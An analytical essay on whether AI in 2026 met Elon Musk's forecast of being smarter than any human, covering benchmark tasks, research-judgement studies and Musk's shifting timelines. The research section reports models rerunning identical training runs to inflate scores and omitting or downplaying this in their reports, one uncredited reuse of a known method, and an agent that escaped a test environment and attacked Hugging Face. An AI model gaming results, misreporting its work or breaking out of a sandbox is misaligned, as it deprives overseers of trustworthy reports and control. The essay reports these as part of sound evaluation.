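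Made-up facts may also no longer be the main problem. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model still does much worse than people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He calls this high intelligence with "very low wisdom". People usually count some of what he calls wisdom as part of being smart, so his complaint is relevant to Musk's forecast.

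### Ten tasks from 2024

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet about AI in 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", an estimate that was too low by December.

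| Task | Human level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its humour and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid | Ordinary adult | Probably within reach |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
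| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Unclear |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best in the world | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best in the world | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best in the world | Arguable |
| Convert written proofs into a form a computer can check | Best in the world | Met in substance |

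These are judgements, since no panel has ruled on any of the tasks. Under the rules, AI can pass a task that nobody has given it if success is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The rules also don't allow ten completely separate systems.

AI is furthest along on the last task. Marcus and Brundage originally asked for arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, then narrowed the task to proofs that rely entirely or almost entirely on material already in formal libraries. An AI would have to convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Nobody appears to have run that exact trial, but denying AI the task for that reason would be relying on a technicality, because agents have since converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which are far harder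 than an ordinary paper. The first conversion of Fermat took 11 days, and Anthropic reports that its newest models did it in 30 hours.

The best evidence on unfamiliar video games is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Commercial games are longer and messier. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months, and that Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that Fable 5 saw only the screen, whereas earlier models had needed maps and other help. However, both games are decades old and guides to them are widely available online, so they are poor tests of learning something new.

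Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best ones won over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, after struggling to win six months earlier. In a separate project that Planned Obsolescence discussed in August, agents playing the sequel won six of ten runs at that setting but none of 21 at a slightly harder one. Both games let the player stop and think, and in July the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs agents couldn't do. The claim about "almost any new video game" therefore seems too strong.

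AI models may be able to read a novel. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI test of finding eight items in texts of up to 512,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical novel. But the test measures finding passages, not understanding why a character lied, and Marcus and Brundage want answers that go beyond the literal text. The film task also requires recognising when to laugh, which a long-text test can't measure.

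Writing biographies and legal briefs depends heavily on not making things up. The AA-Omniscience results are a bad sign for a model writing from memory, but a model that can look up each fact or case should do much better. The coding task calls for 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which very few human programmers could reliably write, so it may be harder than its place among the expert tasks suggests.

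AI's weakest results are in long creative work. Planned Obsolescence scored a set of January predictions in August and found no AI-made text adventure offering ten hours of play at the level of an admired human one. It judged that AI probably could make crude interactive novels, comparable to the worst on sale. The post also mentions "how poor AI agents' writing still is". These are one blogger's judgements, formed with help from two AI models, and they predate the autumn releases. Mollick found creativity, playfulness and a clever twist ending in a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single request. But a short video is a much smaller achievement than an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and there is no sign of a prize-worthy novel.

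The discovery task is the hardest to judge. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption behind many other results, and Anthropic's model found the core of the refutation without human input. Mathematics and computer science have no Nobel Prize, but a panel could reasonably count a result of this importance as Nobel-calibre. A stricter panel would want a discovery about nature. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but solving an open problem isn't enough to make a result Nobel-calibre.

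So AI has essentially passed one of the ten tasks, and there is a good case that it has passed two or three more. Several of the others are uncertain mainly because nobody has tested them properly. The results are odd by human standards, since AI has a stronger claim to having made a great discovery than to having written a good obituary.

### Parties, weddings and kitchens

The same post on Planned Obsolescence considered whether an AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. Each part looked easy, but there was no clear public example of an AI doing the whole job. Two models helped with the scoring. Fable answered that an AI had probably done it without anyone documenting it, and OpenAI's Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened. The author leaned towards Sol's answer but left the question open. A wedding for 100 guests was clearly beyond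 AI, since it takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and other people who change their minds.

An ordinary adult can do both. Neither requires a brilliant idea, but one forgotten booking can spoil a wedding, so the organiser has to be reliable over a long time. A longer job isn't always harder for AI, though. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as jobs took professionals longer. Models finished in minutes some work that takes people hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

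Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. Language models are getting better at controlling robots. On an early version of a robotics test from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. The firm is adding harder tasks because the best models can now do most of the basic ones. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human".

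Clumsy robots are weak evidence against a forecast about intelligence, because a person who loses the use of her hands is no less intelligent. But finding the pans and working out the oven controls in an unfamiliar kitchen is partly a mental skill. If an AI with a good robot body still couldn't do it, that would count against the forecast.

### Whether everyday failures refute the forecast

If the forecast meant that AI would be smarter than any human in every field, its failure at organising a wedding is enough to make the forecast false as of December. Such failures don't affect the one-field reading, because they don't make the 3-SAT algorithm less of an achievement.

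On the whole-person reading, the answer depends on how much the weak fields count. Suppose the smartest person alive scores 65 in every field, and an AI scores 90 in its strong fields and 20 in its weak ones. If the weak fields carry a share w of the total weight, the AI wins when

90 × (1 − w) + 20 × w > 65,

which is true as long as w is below about 36%. An AI can therefore be hopeless at a good many everyday tasks and still come out ahead overall.

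This assumes that each failure affects only its own field, as the brilliant mathematician's trouble with groceries does. But guessing and misreading instructions make an AI worse at law, research, office work and nearly everything else that nobody can check quickly. If they lower its score in the strong fields from 90 to 75, the person wins once the weak fields make up more than about 18% of the weight. Unreliability is therefore a more serious objection to Musk's forecast than the lack of any particular everyday skill.

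## Open-ended research and scientific judgement

Poor judgement does the most harm in work that nobody can check quickly, which includes a lot of scientific research. A researcher has to decide, for example, whether a question deserves a year's work and whether a failed experiment is a good reason to give up. An AI smarter than any human should presumably make these decisions well.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A task is verifiable if an automatic check can determine whether an attempt succeeded. In an open-ended task, the worker has to decide what would count as success, and someone with experience has to judge the result. Kapoor and his co-authors still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Most of the 2026 evidence on this gap comes from research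 on AI itself, because many forecasts depend on whether AI can speed up its own development.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI did best in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from them. Its eight problems in AI research include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then designs the next experiment, continuing until 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall have run out. Everyone gets the same coding agent, so programming skill makes no difference.

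Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and did not allow AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the AI needed,

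where both times are for reaching the same score, the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. One of its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including pay.

This result is impressive, but using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently doesn't necessarily produce research that is 2.3 times as good. The multiplier doesn't count any improvement an AI makes after passing the expert's best score. Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. The 24 experts were also spread over eight tasks, so the AI had to beat the best of about three people on each task, not the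 best in the world.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify the originality of 540 of the AI models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either. They used known methods more or less as published in 92% of their submissions and modified one in the rest. TasteVal therefore shows that AI can beat good researchers at combining and tuning known methods, which is a large part of everyday research, but not whether AI or humans would do better when a problem needs a new idea.

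The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 didn't do this, and it rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real.

Most research also has no ready-made score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never attempted this version, so their performance might have dropped just as much.

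### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard was a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

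The result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the AI's method achieved:

share = (AI's method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline).

If an existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a new method that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15%. Sol's share was 35% on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the scope of the task. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the share at 15%, though that remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

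Both models also overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). This raises the best score even if the method is useless. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating or confusion. Either way, a person would have to recheck everything the models reported.

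Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched the code it was given for "SDPO", rebuilt part of the method and didn't mention where the idea came from. Owen and Bye think its higher score was mostly due to memory, though it could also reflect better research ability. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results, and neither model matched the original paper. These models therefore also seem to have difficulty carrying out a good idea, even when they don't have to think of it.

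The test was somewhat unfair to AI, because Epoch AI picked a human idea that had already worked. Most of people's ideas for new training methods presumably fail, and a single researcher with the same chips might well have failed too. The 15% result is good evidence that these models couldn't invent a strong method on demand, but weaker evidence that they were worse at it than an ordinary researcher.

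### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave its persona paper a 2, "Reject", and the other a 1, "Strong Reject".

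The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors started with.

They did much worse once those ideas ran into trouble. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

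The rejections probably don't come down to bad luck, because the papers got the two lowest grades available and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with it. Luck can affect reviews, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bias is a stronger objection, since the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Two projects are also a very small sample.

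They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. That limit may also partly explain why the model failed Epoch AI's test.

Even with these reservations, the result counts against Musk's forecast. Thousands of people write papers good enough for NeurIPS every year, so an AI smarter than any human should be able to write one too.

### Judging other people's ideas

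Models are still worse than experienced researchers at choosing between research proposals, which is a smaller task than running a project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they preferred the same one as human researchers. Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

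In November, METR's researchers judged that none of the new AI tests they had asked models to design were useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tests treat the experts' opinion as the right answer, so an AI with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. That probably doesn't explain Fable 5's score. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. A superhuman judge would presumably agree with most of those.

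### Proteins in the laboratory

Results in biology are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in open-ended research. A laboratory can establish whether a protein works, but each test takes time and money. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, although protein design usually requires specialised AI.

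In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, it proposed how a designed protein might fit it, then wrote code to explore suitable shapes and building blocks. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). At least one design worked for each target.

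Even an 11% success rate can be useful in drug research, because researchers can test hundreds of designs and keep the few that work. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though the two rates are comparable only if the targets were equally difficult. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer-scored benchmark, but laboratory tests have yet to confirm that result.

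GPT-6.2's protein designs are good evidence of breadth, since the same model also writes software and legal arguments. They are weaker evidence of whether it is better than the best human protein designers, because OpenAI compared it with other software, and those designers would use such software themselves.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it is growing

AI looks better than experts on TasteVal but worse than them in most of the other studies, partly because the studies tested different models. Opus 5.5, which won on TasteVal, is newer than the models that failed to invent a training method or write a good paper.

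The same model can do well in one study and badly in another. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far behind the best experts. Fable 5.1, which gave up on SDPO, had a multiplier of about 1.7. So an AI can be roughly as good as a strong researcher at choosing the next experiment and still be poor at running a project. In TasteVal, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success, and the AI got a score after each attempt. The agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what would answer the question and when they had enough evidence. Kapoor and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the first part of their claim, that there is a gap.

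The lack of an automatic check can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, and the models still did badly. The 45 AI research tasks that Yi and Gosai (2026) present in *Introducing RSI Bench* are also scored numerically, by how much of the distance between a basic solution and a perfect score an AI covers on a hidden test. GPT-6.2 Astra covered 29.7% and Fable 5.2 covered 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. The newest models therefore still have a lot of room to improve on tasks with a definite score, but a perfect score may be out of reach for people too, so these figures don't show that a human would do better.

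The time and computing power each attempt takes may matter as much as whether a computer can check the result. An AI can try thousands of bad ideas for a proof if a computer can check each one quickly. A training run can take hours on expensive chips, so it matters much more which ideas the AI tries first. This would also explain why Anthropic's model invented the core of the 3-SAT algorithm while other models failed to invent a training method.

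There is less support for the claim that the gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects only in the summer of 2026, so their results can't show a trend. The TasteVal tasks with hidden scoring allow a rough comparison of an older and a newer model. Opus 4.5 kept 40% of its multiplier when the scoring rule was hidden, and Opus 5.0 kept 49%, so the gap did not widen in relative terms. In absolute terms it grew from about 0.08 to 0.58, but only because the newer model was much better overall. AI has also improved quickly at some work that only people can judge, as the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index shows.

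The best evidence for a widening gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which looks at the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's, and the difference grew between June and October. But the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolations, so they may be too high. Work inside a company can also be messy without being open-ended.

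Musk's forecast is about what AI can do by a certain date, so the gap matters more to it than the trend. On the every-field reading, poor research judgement is another failure that counts against the forecast, at least for the models tested so far. On the whole-person reading, it lowers an AI's score in many fields at once, as unreliability does. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models. If one of those wrote a paper that the original authors would accept, this objection to the forecast would be much weaker.

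## How Musk restated his timeline during 2026

Musk made at least four more dated forecasts about AI after Davos, and in November he announced that "super intelligence" had arrived. He seldom repeated the Davos wording and sometimes predicted something harder, so a later date doesn't always mean that he had put off the January forecast.

### Testimony in April

Musk had sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he helped found it. On 28 April he was the first witness at the trial in Oakland, California. When his own lawyer asked him about AI, he told the jury that AGI is when AI becomes "as smart as any human — arguably smarter than any human", according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). He thought that point was getting close, and guessed that AI would be "probably as smart as any human as soon as next year".

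Other reporters quoted Musk slightly differently. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, quoted him as guessing that AI would "probably be smarter than any human" the following year. The Associated Press report, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), and SecurityWeek also have "smarter than any human". Reporters working live can easily miss a word. The reports also differ on whether he called the AI of 2026 "scary smart", as Lopatto and Robertson have it, or "very smart", as Wang does.

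If The Verge's wording is right, Musk expected AI to match the smartest person in 2027, whereas at Davos he had expected it to be smarter than any person by then. The difference probably matters less than it seems. Under his definition, the two are almost the same, and no existing test is precise enough to distinguish AI that is slightly smarter than the smartest person from AI that is equally smart.

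In January, Musk gave 2027 as the latest year for his forecast to come true. In April, he said "as soon as next year", which made 2027 sound like the earliest, and he no longer mentioned 2026.

The more natural interpretation of "as soon as next year" is that by April, three months after Davos, Musk had quietly given up on the earlier of his two dates. People don't usually say that about something they think could happen this year. But his view may not have changed. If in January he gave AI smarter than any human a 30% chance of existing by the end of 2026 and a 90% chance by the end of 2027, he could honestly say then that it "might" come in 2026. He could also say in April that it would probably come in 2027, since that year would have 60% of the probability.

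The lawsuit gave Musk some reason to make AGI sound close. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he recalled an understanding that OpenAI's for-profit arm would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", which would have made his complaint more urgent the nearer AGI was. Yet his guess in court was, if anything, more cautious than his January forecast, so the case doesn't seem to have pushed him towards an earlier date. Nobody was likely to ask him for a test, since SecurityWeek reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers not to turn the trial into one about the safety risks of AI.

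### Five years, again

On 23 July The Economist published an interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. This time he compared AI with humanity as a whole. The magazine's article, republished by The Nightly as *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reports his prediction that AI systems "may surpass the sum of all human intelligence" within five years. The video description, reproduced in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), is firmer. According to it, he expects this "in about five years" and thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten.

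Reports of the interview turned one forecast into three:

- Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) has the *computing power* of AI exceeding all human intelligence. A big enough stock of chips could meet that condition however badly people used them.
- Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026) has AI doing any task better than a human within five years, which is a claim about every field and not about a total.
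- RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026) helps to explain the difference. In its Thai translation, Musk first says that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and then infers that there would be almost nothing it did not do better than people, except being human.

Kommersant seems to have reported the inference as if it were the forecast itself. The RYT9 version also keeps the "might", which makes it more likely that The Economist's "may" reflects what Musk said.

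Musk's July 2026 forecast of five years points to the middle of 2031, at most about a year later than the 2030 or 2031 he gave at Davos. When he compared AI with all humans combined in March 2024, his date was 2029, which was also about five years away. More than two years later, he still put the same milestone about five years away.

The interview leaves the forecast for 2026 unresolved. An AI could surpass every individual long before it surpassed all people combined, and Musk assumed in his remarks at Davos that it would.

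### Everything digital, then "all fields"

On 31 August, Musk replied on X to Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. He predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) reports that he excluded physical work, or "shaping atoms", and that he named fields including coding, legal work, accounting and customer support. However, the list of fields comes from a summary circulating on X, so it may be someone else's elaboration of a shorter post.

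This is the clearest test Musk offered all year, and a very demanding one. "Anything digital" covers law, accounting, programming, design and most other desk work. "Superhuman" normally means better than the best person, so Musk was predicting that AI would beat everyone at all such work within 16 months. That is close to the every-field reading, except for physical tasks. At the time, the best agent matched paid freelancers on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

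Free Press Journal softened this to matching or exceeding human ability in "nearly every category of digital work", which would be much easier to meet because it allows ties and exceptions.

Three weeks later Musk went further. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, had predicted in 2021 that nearly every branch of science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years, and in September 2026 he wrote that this was "looking obvious by the day". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Musk called this timeline conservative. "AI will beat all fields by the end of next year," Musk wrote, "or maybe 2028, at the latest".

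Mehta points out that "beat" could mean several things. If it only meant that AI becomes an essential tool in every science, that would already be happening, and Musk would have had little reason to name a date. He presumably meant that AI would outperform the people who work in those fields.

"All fields" is also ambiguous. Chollet was writing about physics, chemistry, biology and archaeology, so Musk may have meant all fields of science. AI could then meet his condition without being able to organise a wedding or write a good novel. This reading would also explain why he allowed an extra year so soon after the August post, which had left out work involving atoms, because chemists run experiments and archaeologists dig. But this may be reading too much into one line on X, and he may just have become slightly less sure.

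### A later date or a harder test

The table compares Musk's statements. Where he gave a range or a year instead of a date, it gives the number of months to both the start and the end of that period.

| Date in 2026 | Deadline | Months ahead | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | End of 2026 ("might") | 11 | Be smarter than any human |
| 22 January | End of 2027 ("no later than") | 23 | Be smarter than any human |
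| 22 January | 2030 or 2031 ("probably") | About 60 | Be smarter than all humans together |
| 28 April | 2027 ("as soon as") | 8 to 20 | Be as smart as, or smarter than, any human |
| 23 July | About mid-2031 | About 60 | Exceed the sum of human intelligence |
| 31 August | End of 2027 | 16 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level |
| About 23 September | End of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" | 15 to 27 | "Beat all fields" |
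| 22 November | Already reached | 0 | Be "unequivocal super intelligence" |

The last column of the table changes along with the deadlines, so the move from 2026 to 2028 does not mean that Musk pushed his forecast back.

Let W be the date on which an AI first passes the whole-person reading, and E the date on which an AI first passes the every-field reading. Since any AI that passes the every-field reading also passes the whole-person one, W can't come after E:

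W ≤ E.

On the whole-person reading, Musk forecast at Davos that W might come by the end of 2026 and would come by the end of 2027. If "all fields" means every kind of mental task, he forecast in September that E would come by the end of 2028. Both forecasts would be right if, for example, W were December 2026 and E were June 2028, so the September forecast doesn't necessarily revise the Davos one.

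The August forecast supports the outer deadline Musk gave at Davos in January. If AI did everything digital better than anyone by the end of 2027, it would almost certainly be smarter than each person overall by then, so Musk could hardly have believed the August forecast while doubting that deadline. The Davos forecast could still come true if the August one fails.

The April statement is different because it uses nearly the same test as the Davos forecast. If Musk postponed the January forecast during the year, he did so in court in April, by dropping the 2026 date.

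This assumes that he meant the whole-person reading at Davos. If he meant that AI would beat the best human in every field, then W is irrelevant and the January and September dates are for the same event. He would then have moved his outer deadline from the end of 2027 to possibly the end of 2028.

Musk has clearly pushed back his date for the strictest test since June 2025, when he expected AI smarter than any human *at anything* that year or, if not, certainly by the end of 2026. By September 2026 he was giving 2027 or 2028 for "all fields". If the two phrases mean roughly the same thing, the deadline slipped by one or two years in 15 months. The September post fits the Davos forecast quite well but is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 one.

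### Shrinking or slipping

Mehta says that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking". Gary Marcus sees a record of missed dates, and in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he counts AGI by 2025 among Musk's promises that proved false. Both descriptions are accurate, but they cover different years.

Mehta begins in 2017, when Musk thought AI would outperform people at everything in about 2030 to 2040. By 2024 he expected AI smarter than any individual by the end of 2025. The two forecasts use somewhat different tests, but his date was now at least four years earlier, and perhaps fourteen. Musk had really changed his view, and progress since 2017 suggests that the change was in the right direction.

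Marcus's complaint is about what happened after 2024. The end of 2025 passed, and Musk changed his date to the end of 2026 or 2027. Mehta describes this change too as Musk moving the date "forward again", but the end of 2026 is a year later than the end of 2025. The Davos forecast shortened the timeline only compared with his 2017 and 2022 forecasts.

The time between Musk's forecasts and his predicted dates fell from more than a decade in 2017 to less than five years in 2020, and to 21 months in the spring of 2024. Then it stopped falling. His firm deadline was 23 months away at Davos in January 2026, and the end of 2027 was 20 months away when he testified in April. Developers may be making progress, but a deadline that stays about two years away gives little information about when they will succeed.

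Musk has kept predicting that AI will reach this level in about two years, so his confidence should carry little weight on its own. He spoke with much the same assurance in 2024 and 2026, and the 2024 forecast was wrong. AI could still arrive on his latest schedule after missing the earlier ones.

### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

On 22 November Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Investment Watch Blog embedded the post the same day. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a thread on the forum Free Republic that cites the news site The Ticker, describes the post as a reply to Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about science and risk, but doesn't quote what she wrote. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out two days earlier and may have prompted Musk's post, but that is a guess.

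Taken at face value, the post announces more than Musk had forecast. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense would be smarter than any human, so his January forecast would have come true 39 days before the end of the year. However, both nouns in the post give reason to doubt this reading.

#### A new name for AI

At the end of September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because, Kommersant reports him as saying, "artificial" suggests something that isn't real. RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск призвал называть ИИ суперинтеллектом* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Маск призвал называть ИИ суперинтеллектом* (2026) reported on 4 October that Musk had also called for the change. According to Kommersant, he wrote that "super intelligence" was better and should replace "AI".

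On 19 October, Musk wrote that many people would be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. EconoTimes notes in *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) that he didn't define "one-shotted" or explicitly say that the intelligences were AI, so his meaning is uncertain. He apparently meant that a very persuasive AI could win people over at the first attempt. Kommersant's headline presented the post as an admission that AI might surpass most people's intelligence, but a system can be more persuasive than most people without being smarter overall.

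If "super intelligence" were simply the new word for AI, the November post would mean that unequivocal AI had arrived. That sounds odd, because AI has existed for decades. But if the old name was a problem because it made AI sound fake, Musk could have meant that nobody can now deny the intelligence is real. That would be a much weaker claim than saying AI is smarter than any human.

The older meaning still seems more likely. People don't usually announce the arrival of something that has been around for years, and "unequivocal" suggests that AI had passed a disputed threshold. Musk had also used "superintelligence" in the older sense in June 2025, long before the change of name. He probably meant that AI had become superhuman in some important way. He didn't say in which way, name a system or mention his Davos prediction.

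#### The singularity had already begun

The post's second sentence is weaker evidence, because Musk had been announcing the singularity all year. On 31 January, nine days after Davos, he responded to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting "Just the very early stages of the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported in February. In late July, after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had said much the same on a podcast.

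"Singularity" has several meanings. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) uses it for the moment when AI exceeds human intelligence. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technology. Marcus complains that none of the executives who use the word has defined it. He cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and would then design still better machines. Good's first condition is even stricter than the every-field reading, because the machine must surpass people by a wide margin.

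Musk can't have had Good's meaning in mind in July. That month, according to Advanced Television, he called superintelligent AI inevitable, which suggests he thought it didn't exist yet. In August he said AI was more than a year away from superhuman ability at everything digital. He seems to use "singularity" to mean a period of very fast change that can begin before AI has surpassed people in every field.

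Live Science reports that Musk's evidence included AI systems hacking outside computers and solving open mathematical problems. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, replied that the break-ins showed how badly the companies had sealed off their tests. This is a good objection to the hacking evidence, since getting past poor security doesn't require exceptional intelligence. But it doesn't apply to the mathematical results, which were already impressive in July and far more so by November.

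Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected more generally that on an exponential curve, the future always looks impossibly steep and the past flat. If an ability doubles every year, next year's level is always twice today's and last year's was half, so every year feels like the turning point. Musk's sense that AI has reached a special moment is therefore poor evidence that it has. Seth also argued that being very good at even a large number of things isn't enough, because the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". That standard is fair for the singularity but too high for the Davos forecast, which on its most natural reading only requires AI to be ahead overall.

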